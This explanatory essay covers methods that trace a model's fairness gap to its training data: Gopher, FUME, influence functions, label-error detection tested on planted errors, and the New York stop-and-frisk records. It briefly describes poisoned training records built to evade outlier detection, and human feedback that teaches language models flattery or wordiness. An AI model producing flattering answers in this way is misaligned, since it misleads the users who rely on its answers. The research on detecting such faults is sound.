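The German credit data describe 1,000 account holders and label each as a good or bad credit risk. Pradhan and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on part of the data, and it favoured people aged 45 or over. With a minimum support of 5%, Gopher produced its explanations in 18 seconds. The top two were:

| Pattern | Support | Bias removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
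| Women aged 45 or over | 5.00% | 55.2% | 11.0 |
| Men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all credits | 6.25% | 35.8% | 5.7 |

The first subset is smaller than the second and has a larger effect, so its score is almost twice as high. The percentages suggest a training set of 800 people. If so, more than half of the gap depended on 40 women.

When Pradhan and colleagues inspected the records, they found mostly older people labelled as good risks. Deleting these records weakens the link between age and good credit in the training data, so the retrained model relies less on age. The labels may still be right, since the women in these records may all have repaid their loans. The paper doesn't compare the labels with whether the loans were repaid.

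### Changing records instead of deleting them

Deleting a record discards all its values, even if only one is wrong. Gopher therefore also produces update-based explanations. For a subset it has already found, it looks for the one change that would shrink the gap most if applied to every record in it, such as adding eight hours to each person's working week.

Influence functions don't suit this search, so Gopher approximates retraining with one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its error:

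new parameters ≈ old parameters − (step size / n) × (gradients of the unchanged records + gradients of the changed records)

The program adjusts the change repeatedly to reduce the gap further. If a value becomes impossible, such as a category that doesn't exist, the program moves the record to the nearest possible one.

In the German data, the best update changed the women aged 45 or over to men under 45. This removed 42.0% of the bias, compared with 55.2% for deleting them. The update for the older men with good repayment records made them younger and gave them a less favourable credit history. This removed 21.6% of the bias, compared with 35.8% for deletion.

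These updates show which associations the model relies on, here the one between age and good credit. An investigator can use them to decide which columns to examine first. They are not corrections to the data, since the women really were women and most were presumably over 45.

The updates may also suggest the wrong repair when a label is wrong, because they change a record's input features, and none of the published examples changes a label. If the faulty data transfer caused the bank's 200 refusals, the right repair is to change the decisions back. An update-based explanation might instead propose changing the women's credit histories from good to bad, so that their refusals are consistent with the decisions for other applicants. That would close the gap but add 200 errors to the table.

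### Choices that change the answer

The analyst has to choose a minimum support, and the choice can affect the results. The top three German patterns have supports of 5.00%, 6.25% and 5.13%, all close to the 5% minimum. Dividing by support favors small subsets, so a different minimum might have produced a different list. Pradhan and colleagues offer some evidence against this concern. When they lowered the minimum to 1% in other experiments, small patterns did little to reduce bias, and much larger ones, covering about 27% of the data, dominated the list.

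Any minimum subset size excludes rare errors. If the bank had wrongly refused only five women, they would make up 0.25% of the data, and Gopher would not report them. Outlier detection is more likely to find a group this small, so the two methods complement each other.

The choice of fairness measure matters even more. If the officers' recorded decisions determine who is deserving, the bank's model has no equal opportunity gap. There is then nothing for Gopher to explain, and responsibility is undefined because calculating it means dividing by the gap, which is zero. If a good credit history determines who is deserving, the 200 women account for the whole gap.

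Influence functions also assume that the error function has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it, and neural networks usually violate these assumptions. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a small neural network on census income data, second-order estimates greatly understated the effects of deleting training data, and deleting the top subset removed only 12% of the bias. Such a low figure could mean that no small subset is responsible for the bias, or that the search missed the one that is.

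Explanations can be fragile, as a simpler method used for comparison with Gopher shows. It calculates a first-order influence score for each record, then fits a decision tree to the scores and takes its explanations from the branches. On the German data, the results depended on which of two software libraries had fitted the original model, so someone investigating the bank's lending would have examined different records depending on the library. With PyTorch, the tree split first on age, and its top two explanations agreed with Gopher's. With scikit-learn, it split first on the instalment rate and gave entirely different explanations, though the top two still removed 32% and 33% of the bias.

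### Unlearning for random forests

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Its predictions change in jumps as the data change, so it lacks the smooth error function that influence functions need. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) presented FUME, which replaces the influence-function estimate with machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the effect of some training records from a trained model.

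FUME uses a forest in which the splits near the top of each tree are random, so they seldom depend on particular records. Lower down, each tree stores the counts it used to choose its splits. When FUME deletes a subset, it updates these counts and rebuilds only the branches where a different split has become better.

In theory the result is equivalent to retraining from scratch, in that both procedures have the same chance of producing any given forest. Surve and Pradhan compared the two for 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 subsets defined by patterns, and found that most estimates were close. For subsets covering 5% to 15% of the data, however, they report differences of up to 25%. Randomness in training may explain these differences, because the two procedures can still produce different forests in any one run.

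FUME's search also differs from Gopher's. The analyst sets a maximum support as well as a minimum, and FUME can still merge patterns above the maximum into smaller ones. It drops a merged pattern only if that pattern has lower responsibility than one it was merged from, so it keeps patterns that tie. It could therefore find the group of 200 refused women in the bank's data.

Like Gopher's experiment, FUME's test on the German data used statistical parity and treated age as the protected attribute. The top subsets have nothing in common with Gopher's:

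| Pattern | Support | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn checking account, high number of dependants | 5.00% | 97.8% |
| Savings of 100 to 500 marks, skilled job | 7.13% | 95.6% |
| Instalment plan at a bank, no other debtors | 12.00% | 93.4% |

Deleting two more subsets removed 91.2% and 89.9% of the bias. None of the five patterns includes age. Their responsibilities add up to about 468%, so responsibility can't be a share of the bias. The total can exceed 100% because the gap between groups isn't a sum of contributions from individual records, and deleting any one of several subsets may be enough to close it.

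Some of the disagreement with Gopher may be due to different models learning different things from the same data, and some may be due to chance. If Surve and Pradhan kept 200 of the 1,000 people for testing, the smaller age group would have had about 80 members, and a gap of ten points would be about eight decisions. A deletion that changed those eight decisions by chance would seem to explain almost the entire gap.

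On a much larger set of census records, with about 140,000 people, the best subset in the same size range removed only 27% of the bias. Surve and Pradhan say that a small fraction of such a large dataset is unlikely to account for much of the gap. But a 10% subset grows with the dataset, and a large test set also makes it less likely that a deletion will appear to reduce bias by chance. Comparing each subset with many random subsets of the same size would help to show how much of the reduction is due to chance.

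They also found that the top subsets in the German data changed with the fairness measure. No single subset accounted for the bias on all the measures they tried.

### Asking about other labels and other groups

Deletion answers only one question about a record. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, ask how a model's gap would change if a record had a different label, came from a different group or had different features. They replace a record z with an altered version z′ and estimate the effect with a first-order influence function. In the notation above, it is:

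change in gap ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the gap) · H⁻¹ × (gradient of z − gradient of z′)

This subtracts the pull of the old record and adds the pull of the new one.

Changing someone's group is harder than changing a label, because other details may have to change too. If a female applicant had been a man, his job, income and working hours might also have been different. Yao and Liu train a neural network to turn the records of one group into realistic records of the other while changing them as little as possible. The original model then supplies the new label. For example, one of the women the bank refused would become a man with a good history and part-time work, and the model would label him "approved". Yao and Liu stress that these records are practical approximations and do not show what would have happened to a person of another sex.

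Yao and Liu tested the method on an artificial dataset and three real ones, replacing the highest-scoring records and retraining the model. Changing labels greatly reduced unfairness in the real datasets but not in the artificial one. They suspected this was because they had given the artificial data clean labels. When they added label errors to it, changing labels became more effective.

This makes their method more informative than deletion. If new labels would close a gap and other changes would not, an investigator has some reason to check the labels first. This is only a hint, because changing a label is a more abrupt intervention than the others, and Yao and Liu point out that it tends to have the largest estimated influence anyway. At the bank, changing the 200 refusals to approvals would close the gap whether a computer or a prejudiced officer had produced them. Changing the part-time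 men's 200 approvals to refusals would also close it.

### Influence estimates in large language models

Gopher's experiments used small models. Large language models learn to predict text from billions of words, so retraining one to check an explanation is often impractical, and an investigator may have to rely on the estimates. Studies from 2026 tested how accurate such estimates are. They examined grammar, facts and refusals to answer rather than gaps between groups, but they used the same kind of formula.

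*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) trained models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammar pattern or fact. This showed which patterns and facts a model had learned from those sentences. The paper then checked whether influence functions ranked the same sentences among the ten most influential.

Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained one grammar pattern, but the best result was 30% for another pattern and 35% for facts. When a model had learned from Wikipedia that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the top sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France. Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern or fact were still indirectly relevant, so the rankings were far from random. But for the pattern with the 30% result, an ordinary keyword search found the sentences perfectly.

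Influence functions can fail in this way for theoretical reasons. Developers rarely train neural networks until the error reaches its minimum, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even an exact calculation would have limits, since retraining a network twice on the same data can give different results. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may wrongly identify data as the cause of a problem.

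Tracing a model's output to its sources is particularly hard when many documents repeat the same information, which matters for bias because systematic errors repeat by definition. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. A method that approximates the Hessian in more detail fell from 70% to 45%.

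Yu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The methods average over every word of a document, although only a few words state the fact. And the usual error function gives almost no gradient to a word that the model already predicts confidently:

usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. As p approaches 1, the usual gradient approaches zero. Similarly, the gradients for the women the bank refused almost vanished once the model had learned to refuse them.

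Switching to the gradient of the negative log-odds and scoring only the most influential words raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new gradient also helped on a separate set of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the old scoring. Some of the poor results therefore came from choices in the methods that can be fixed, but Yu and colleagues still advise caution in real-world use.

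Finding influential records doesn't guarantee that deleting them will have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how training data affects whether four language models decline to answer questions that have no answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the training examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. But rewriting the answers in the selected examples changed the behaviour strongly and in the intended direction, much more than rewriting the answers in random ones.

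This is a problem for any method that defines an example's responsibility by the effect of deleting it. It suggests that influence scores can find examples that can change a behaviour even when deleting them has little effect. But rewriting an example also teaches the model something new, so the success of rewriting doesn't prove that the original example caused the behaviour. In the German credit data, where the model was much simpler, deleting examples worked better than updating them.

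### Responsible records can be correct

The most serious objection to these explanations is that a subset of accurate records can have as high a responsibility score as a subset of errors, even when every estimate is exact. This is because responsibility compares two gaps, and its definition does not consider whether the records are true.

The bank's data contain such a subset. If the analyst deletes the 200 part-time men with good histories and leaves the women's records alone, all the remaining part-time workers with good histories are women whom the officers refused. A retrained model that extends this pattern to men will approve only full-time workers with good histories, who make up 30% of each sex. The gap is then zero, and the men's records have a responsibility of 1, support of 10% and a score of 10, the same as the women's. Yet the officers treated these men properly, and the table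 records this correctly. Acting on this explanation would deny loans to 200 creditworthy men without helping any women.

Surve and Pradhan found a similar case in real data. They trained a model on a US health survey to predict who would use a lot of medical care, and measured the model's gap between racial groups. Deleting everyone with a cancer diagnosis, about 6% of the records, removed 71% of the gap. They suggest that poor data collection or unjustified discrimination might explain the gap. But people with cancer do need more care, so correct diagnoses could also produce a gap if they are more common in one group than another.

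They also tested a crude baseline that deletes every unfavourable record of the disadvantaged group. In the German data, this deleted 14.75% of the records and removed 85.5% of the bias without checking any labels. In the census income data, deleting all married people, about 47% of the records, removes almost the whole gap between men and women. Pradhan and colleagues justify dividing responsibility by support with the extreme case of deleting the entire dataset, which leaves a model that guesses at random and treats everyone equally. Dividing by support rules out very large deletions, but a small subset of correct records can still get a high score.

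Conversely, a fault in the data can have little or no responsibility for a model's bias. Errors that affect men and women equally may reduce the model's accuracy without widening the gap between them. Missing records can't belong to any subset because they aren't in the data to be deleted. If the bank filed approved joint loans under the husbands' names, the 200 refusals that Gopher links to the bias are all recorded correctly, and the fault lies in applications that the table doesn't attribute to women. The refusals would still be a useful clue, because anyone who asked why the bank had never approved such a woman might discover how it filed joint loans.

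None of this contradicts Pradhan and colleagues, who say only that the subsets may contain faults. Checking 40 files is much easier than checking 800, but how much that helps depends on whether those 40 are more likely to contain a fault than 40 chosen some other way.

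## Finding wrong labels, and testing the method on planted errors

To test whether a method can find wrong labels, researchers usually change some labels in a dataset, train a model on the altered data, and count how many of the changed labels the method finds. The count shows whether records the method picks out are more likely to be wrong than records chosen some other way. The result depends heavily on which labels the researchers change and on who labelled the test cases.

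### Two signs of a wrong label

A wrong label usually contradicts the labels of similar records, so a model that fits it will fit those records less well. Self-influence can reveal this conflict by estimating how much a training record reduces the model's loss (the error that training tries to minimise) on that same record. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), clean records usually have low self-influence because other data support them, while a model has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled one.

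The other sign is harm to test cases that the model misjudges. An influence function estimates how giving training record j more weight would change the loss on test case k:

harm of j to k ≈ −(gradient for k) · H⁻¹ × (gradient for j)

A positive score means that the record raises the loss on the test case, and a negative score means that it lowers it.

A harmful training record isn't necessarily mislabeled. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a model on unaltered images of handwritten digits and examined a 4 that the model had misclassified as a 2. The harmful training images were 2s that looked like this 4.

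The invented bank shows how the two signs differ. Suppose all 200 part-time women with good histories deserved loans, and the model has a separate parameter for them. The analyst also has one test case, a similar woman whose label an expert has checked and set to "approved". The formula then gives these scores, with self-influence written as a positive number:

| Women wrongly refused, out of 200 | Self-influence of a wrong refusal | Self-influence of a correct approval | Harm of a wrong refusal to the test case |
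|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 170 | 1.8 | 57 | 10 |

Like cleanlab, self-influence fails once most of the labels are wrong, because it then flags the correct approvals. The harm score stays at 10 no matter how common the wrong refusals are, and the correct approvals always get a negative score.

This advantage comes entirely from the expert's label. If the test case had come from the officers' own files, marked "refused", the signs would reverse, so the wrong refusals would look helpful and the correct approvals harmful. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) makes this requirement explicit. It assumes that correct records reduce the loss on a clean validation set, a group of cases kept out of training, and that mislabelled records increase it.

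Gopher can explain a statistical parity gap without checked test labels, but its scores then can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that also widens the gap.

### Random errors and errors concentrated in one group

Most tests plant errors at random, and random errors are the easiest kind to find. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* changed 10% of the labels at random, and *f-INE* (2025) changed 20% in a dataset of handwritten digits.

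Errors about people often depend on who they are. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, point to evidence that women and people on low incomes often get less accurate diagnoses than men, and that employers rate a résumé differently depending on the ethnic origin they infer from the name. They study errors whose rate differs between groups:

P(recorded refusal | deserved approval, woman) ≠ P(recorded refusal | deserved approval, man)

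Such errors also distort fairness measurements. In one of their worked examples, group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier identifies 50% of the deserving people in each group according to the recorded labels, so it appears to have no equal opportunity gap. But according to the true labels, it identifies 50% in group A and 67% in group B.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, tested cleanlab's method, confident learning, on this kind of error. They simulated 10,000 people, 30% of them in a disadvantaged minority. They gave unfavourable labels to 40% of the minority members who deserved favourable ones, and favourable labels to 20% of the majority members who deserved unfavourable ones. The opposite error occurred at a rate of 5% in each group. Removing the labels that confident learning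 flagged left the minority's remaining labels with a higher rate of wrongly unfavourable ones than removing labels at random did. Confident learning also removed many of the minority's correct favourable labels.

They solve this by training a separate model for each group and running confident learning within each one. Suppose the bank's 200 wrong refusals were scattered at random among all 500 women with good histories, while all 500 men with good histories were approved. A joint model would give these women a 60% probability of approval and the men 100%. The threshold for approval would be the average predicted probability among the 800 approved applicants, or 85%, so the method would flag nothing. With a model trained only on women, the threshold would be 60%, and the method would flag all 200 wrong refusals.

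In the bank's actual table, however, all the errors are in part-time workers' records. A separate model trained only on women learns to refuse every woman who works part-time, so it flags nothing either. Removing working hours from its inputs would restore the 60% and the 200 flags, but only an analyst who already suspected working hours would think to do that. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky acknowledge that errors that depend on other attributes need new methods.

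Standard label checks can catch random errors as long as those errors are a minority, but they tend to miss concentrated errors. Outlier detectors are poorly suited to finding either kind.

Self-influence has similar limits. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways of turning influence scores into error detectors on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best at finding random label errors. It did worse when errors were rare, and much worse when they affected only one class. The one-class test also had fewer wrong labels overall, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from the errors being confined to one class.

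In another experiment, they added one class of images from a different dataset to the training data, such as pictures of one type of clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them all the same arbitrary label from the existing classes. The model learned to assign that label to the added images with 100% accuracy, and none of the four signals could separate them from the rest. This is very close to the bank's problem, because the model has learned a consistent error so well that the error no longer conflicts with anything. Three of the signals used clean validation data, but that data probably contained no similar images whose predictions the wrong label could make worse.

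The signals also missed outliers that Myrtakis and colleagues had made by corrupting images, so an analyst who relies on influence scores still needs ordinary outlier detection.

### Gopher's test with planted records

Pradhan and colleagues tested their claim about outlier detection by adding poisoned records to the training data, which are artificial records that an attacker designs to make a model less fair or less accurate. Local Outlier Factor, which looks for records in unusually sparse surroundings, found none of the poisoned records. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned records having a distribution similar to that of the original data.

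They then grouped the training data into clusters of similar records and ranked the clusters by their estimated influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the poisoned records.

This is limited evidence that influence can reveal faults that an outlier detector misses. The test used only one detector, which was not a label-error detector such as cleanlab, and only one kind of planted record, made by an attack meant to evade detection. Some data-entry mistakes and careless labels may be easier for an outlier detector to find, because they are not designed to evade detection.

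The comparison is also uneven, because Local Outlier Factor flags single records while the influence method returned whole clusters. The paper doesn't report how large the clusters were or how many unpoisoned records they contained. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records were poisoned, and the top two clusters contained 70 of those. If the clusters held 100 records in total, 70% of the records a reviewer checked would be poisoned. If they held 500, only 14% would be, slightly more than the 10% in the whole dataset.

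The test didn't use Gopher's pattern search either. Standard clustering algorithms formed the clusters, so the test doesn't show that a pattern like "female and aged 45 or over" would have isolated the poisoned records. Pradhan and colleagues call the results promising and leave a detailed study to future work.

### Relabelled digits and X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues ran a clearer test that counted false alarms. They took about 11,800 images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s (about 1,190 images) as 4s. They trained a small neural network on this data and averaged each training image's harm score over all the test images the network misclassified.

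A threshold of 0.5 would flag almost 90% of the relabelled images and 0.4% of the others. That is about 1,070 relabelled images and 42 others, so about 96% of the flagged labels would be wrong. Checking only the flagged images, less than a tenth of the dataset, would be enough to correct most of the errors.

The method worked less well on chest X-rays. The model had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. The relabelled X-rays again tended to have higher harm scores, but many others scored high too. In the examples they show, three of the ten most harmful X-rays had changed labels, compared with all ten of the most harmful digit images.

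They regard three wrong labels out of ten as more than chance would produce, but a single example can't establish that. If 20% of all training labels were wrong, ten X-rays picked at random would include at least three mislabeled ones about a third of the time. The share was probably closer to 10%, because they changed only positive labels and the two classes were fairly balanced. In that case the chance would be about 7%.

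Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned the X-rays well enough, and that calculating influence from only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable. They also counted every unchanged label as correct. If the original X-ray labels contained mistakes, some of the apparent false alarms were real errors.

Jørgensen and colleagues didn't compare influence with an outlier detector, so the digit result shows that influence can find these errors but not that other tools would miss them. Cleanlab might well have found them, because the chance of an error depended only on the true class, as confident learning assumes. They treat the 9s as a stand-in for a mistreated subgroup, but four-fifths of the 9s kept their correct labels, while the bank's part-time women have no correct labels left.

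### Errors that affect the gap between groups

A method that is good at finding wrong labels can still miss the ones that matter for fairness. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) first measured how label errors affect different groups. They mostly used calibration, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying will repay.

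The researchers flipped labels at random, and calibration still changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. Flipping 5% of the training labels was enough to make a significant difference for the smallest groups. They suggest that a small group has too few correct examples left to outweigh the wrong ones. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors protected the majority better than the minority. Label errors can therefore create unequal results even when they don't target any group.

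Wrong test labels distort the audit. In one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the same model's measured calibration error by at least 20%.

Adebayo and colleagues then estimated how changing each training label would affect a group's calibration, and ranked the labels by the estimated effect. They flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random and checked how many of the top 50 in the ranking were wrong. Their ranking did 10% to 40% better than the alternatives. Looking for records with a high training loss worked badly, possibly because a large model can memorise wrong labels until their loss is low.

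They also changed the top 20% of labels automatically and trained the model a little further. Calibration improved for every group, and the smallest group improved most. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, changing the labels their method selects can't make a group's calibration worse. But the theorem doesn't establish that the selected labels are wrong, so someone still has to check them before changing them.

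### Labels that decide one person's case

A person refused by a model may care more about whether biased labels decided their own case than about the overall gap. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* describes a way to investigate this by searching for a counterfactual dataset. This is a copy of the training data with a few labels changed, so that a model retrained on it would decide the case differently.

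Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method ranks the labels by two scores. One comes from linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is a recorded label, and its weight z is how much that label contributes to this person's prediction. The other score measures how similarly the neural network processes the person and each training record. The program changes the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks the decision. It repeats this with more labels, up to a limit.

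In the German credit data, testing every permitted single-label change showed that one change could reverse the decision in 38 of 182 test cases. The method found such a change in all 38, while random changes succeeded in 17. On four larger datasets, where the method could change up to 0.1% of the labels, it reversed the decision in 9% to 22% of the test cases, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for random changes.

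A solution proves that the decision depended on a handful of labels, and it identifies the files for an investigator to open. It doesn't prove that those labels were wrong, because changing a correct label can also reverse a decision.

The absence of a solution is also weak evidence that a decision was fair. At the bank, 0.1% of the training data is two labels, but the program would have to change at least 101 of the 200 refusals to make the model approve a part-time woman with a good history. A decision based on a large, consistent error therefore looks more secure than one based on a few mistakes.

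### Labeller bias in human feedback

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. They train a reward model on these choices to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the people comparing answers favour long or flattering ones regardless of quality, the language model may learn to be wordy or flattering.

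Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted both biases in comparisons from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, using a separate training set of 15,000 comparisons for each bias. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one set so that the longer answer won, and 4.17% in the other so that the more flattering answer won. This is a much better test of Pradhan and colleagues' claim than random flips, because the errors are systematic and Min and colleagues compared influence directly with outlier detectors.

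The table shows each method's AUC, which here is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen reversed label higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Length bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis distance (outlier detector) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours (outlier detector) | 0.58 | 0.53 |

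The outlier detectors did only slightly better than guessing, even though Min and colleagues gave them the most favourable layer of the network. But using influence to catch 80% of the labels reversed for length would also flag about a third of the unchanged ones. At that rate, an analyst would check roughly 5,500 comparisons to find 790 planted errors, or one error in every seven comparisons, compared with one in fifteen when checking at random.

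The influence method also relied on a carefully chosen validation set. For length bias, the set contained only comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer. An analyst therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it. Fifty comparisons were enough, but the set has to resemble the training data. With comparisons from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

A validation set that always favours short answers may also penalise people who preferred a long answer for good reasons. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose by up to 14 percentage points on comparisons where the shorter answer was better, and fell by up to 7 where the longer answer was better. Across both kinds of comparison, all the length-bias models were right only 47% to 49% of the time, no better than chance, so it is hard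 to say whether the new labels were an improvement.

Min and colleagues got their most useful result from the original dataset, with no planted errors. People reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and judged 47 of the labels to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. The method's selection therefore contained more than three times as many wrong labels as the random sample, though about half of the labels it selected weren't wrong. Min and colleagues didn't repeat this check with the labels an outlier detector would have selected.

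In another experiment, they tried to correct the labeller's rule instead of individual labels. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and wordiness. They used influence scores based on 432 of the expert's choices to find which of the non-expert's 8,218 choices did the most harm, and the program used these to estimate better weights. The non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by about 16 percentage points. When they used the two outlier detectors instead of influence scores, agreement fell. Correcting the rule is an attractive approach to systematic errors because a single bad rule can produce thousands of wrong labels.

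### What planted errors can show about real ones

Researchers who plant errors know which labels they changed, so they can count both the errors a method misses and its false alarms. Min and colleagues' review of real labels could not do this, because nobody knows how many errors remained in the unchecked comparisons.

But whoever plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. Recovering random flips is little evidence that a method would find a group like the bank's 200 women. Adebayo and colleagues warn that real errors may do less damage than their random flips. Real errors may also do more, since Zhu and colleagues found that blanks placed in the most harmful pattern did more damage than blanks placed at random. Influence did better than outlier detectors in both direct comparisons, one by Pradhan and colleagues and one by Min and colleagues. Together, these cover only poisoned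 records and two kinds of labeller bias, which is too little to tell how often influence would find the label errors in an ordinary credit file.

Labelling the same data twice, once roughly and once carefully, gives a more realistic test than planting errors, because the errors it reveals are real if the careful labels are right. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky did this with hate speech. The recorded labels came from a single survey question, and the better ones from a measure that covered eight aspects of each post and excluded inconsistent raters. Separate models for posts about young adults and posts about older people found more of the differences between the two sets of labels than ordinary confident learning did, with similar precision.

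An analyst who can't afford to relabel much data can still plant errors in it before trusting an explanation:

1. Set aside test cases whose labels someone has checked against the original files.
2. Choose a pattern that resembles the suspected fault, change the labels of the records that match it, and keep a list of them. The change has to widen the gap being explained.
3. Retrain the model, then run both the explanation method and the standard checks.
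4. Count how many of the planted errors each method finds and how many sound records it flags. Compare the results with random groups of the same size.
5. Repeat the test with larger and smaller groups and with different shares of wrong labels, and run it once with nothing planted.

At the bank, the analyst might change the approvals of 60 full-time women under 30 with good histories to refusals. The model would then approve 24% of women instead of 30%, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 26. If deleting the 60 records brought the gap back to 20, their responsibility would be 6/26, or 23%. But they make up only 3% of the data, so Gopher couldn't report them with a minimum support of 5%. With a minimum of 2% it could, and the test would show whether the search finds them or drops them in favour of a broader pattern such as "female". If the search misses the planted errors, its failure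 to find any in the original data isn't evidence that there are none.

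## Recognising historical discrimination in accurate records

A researcher who plants an error in a dataset notes the correct value first and can restore it later. Records of historical discrimination cannot be corrected this way because they are already accurate. If prejudiced loan officers refused the invented bank's 200 part-time women, "refused" is the correct entry for all of them.

The error is in how a developer interprets the label. "Refused" records an officer's decision, but a developer who trains a classifier on it to find good borrowers treats it as "would not have repaid", which may be false for these women. A regulator investigating the officers would want the column left unchanged, because it accurately shows what they decided.

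### New York's stop-and-frisk records

Pradhan and colleagues ran Gopher on real records of this kind, of 72,548 people whom New York police officers stopped and questioned. The model predicted which of them the officers would frisk, or pat down for weapons. The gap was between racial groups, and "not frisked" was the favourable outcome.

The top pattern was Black people under 25 whom officers stopped outdoors and who fitted no relevant description, such as a suspect's. It covered 16.9% of the data, about 12,000 people, and deleting it removed 25.6% of the bias. The next two patterns removed 13.7% and 8.2%. In the German credit data, deleting a subset covering 5% of the records removed more than half of the gap. Discrimination that runs through a whole city's policing may be spread over too many records for any small subset to explain most of it.

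Pradhan and colleagues describe the three patterns as Black people whom officers frisked and white people whom they didn't. Both kinds of record lead a model to associate race with frisking, so deleting either kind narrows the gap. The top pattern from the simpler decision-tree method they used for comparison was white people outdoors who weren't thin and fitted no relevant description. It had a support of 13.2%, and deleting its records removed 27% of the bias.

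The two explanations are nearly mirror images. An analyst who saw only the second might conclude that officers had been too lenient with white people. The size of the gap doesn't show which group the officers treated wrongly, but the law helps determine this. An officer may frisk someone only on a reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous. If there is no description to match and no other ground for suspicion, the officer shouldn't frisk the person, whatever their race. For this pattern, the treatment of white people looks like the proper standard, and the frisks of Black people need a justification.

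The third pattern is harder to judge. It covers white people who seemed to be "casing a victim", or studying someone as a possible target, and whom officers did not frisk. Pradhan and colleagues call this "a clear case of discrimination". It may be, but that depends on how often officers frisked Black people who behaved the same way, and those people aren't in the pattern. Gopher's best update changed the records so that they no longer described the people as casing a victim. This removed 13.7% of the bias, more than deleting the records did, by replacing what officers had reported with something nobody had observed.

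### What the court found

Pradhan and colleagues point out that the practice behind these records was unconstitutional. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), the federal judge Shira Scheindlin examined 4.4 million stops from January 2004 to June 2012. She held the city liable for violating both the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. Neither side disputed these figures:

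| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the city's residents in 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of all stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Stops in which the officer recorded using force | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| Stops in which officers seized a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops in which officers seized other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Officers frisked people in 52% of the stops and found a weapon in only 1.5% of those frisks. They also seized weapons from a smaller share of the Black people they stopped than of the white people. This suggests they acted on weaker suspicion when the person was Black, but it doesn't prove it, because average seizure rates can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to everyone.

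Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion, and thought the real number was probably far higher. She also found an unconstitutional stop or frisk in 14 of the 19 individual stops she considered from trial testimony. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she held that the police department had been deliberately indifferent to the discrimination. The finding closest to Gopher's top pattern concerns age. The ABA Journal reports that the department had an unwritten policy of targeting people it considered suspicious, which in practice meant young Black and Latino people. A new mayor later dropped the city's appeal.

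The ruling is evidence that the pattern reflects how the police behaved, but it doesn't verify the individual records. Much of it concerns whom officers stopped, while the model's gap concerns whom they frisked afterwards. If an officer stopped a Black man for no reason and then released him without a frisk, these data count that as a favourable outcome. Officers made at least 314,000 stops a year in the period the court examined, so the 72,548 people in the data either represent a fraction of those stops or come from another period.

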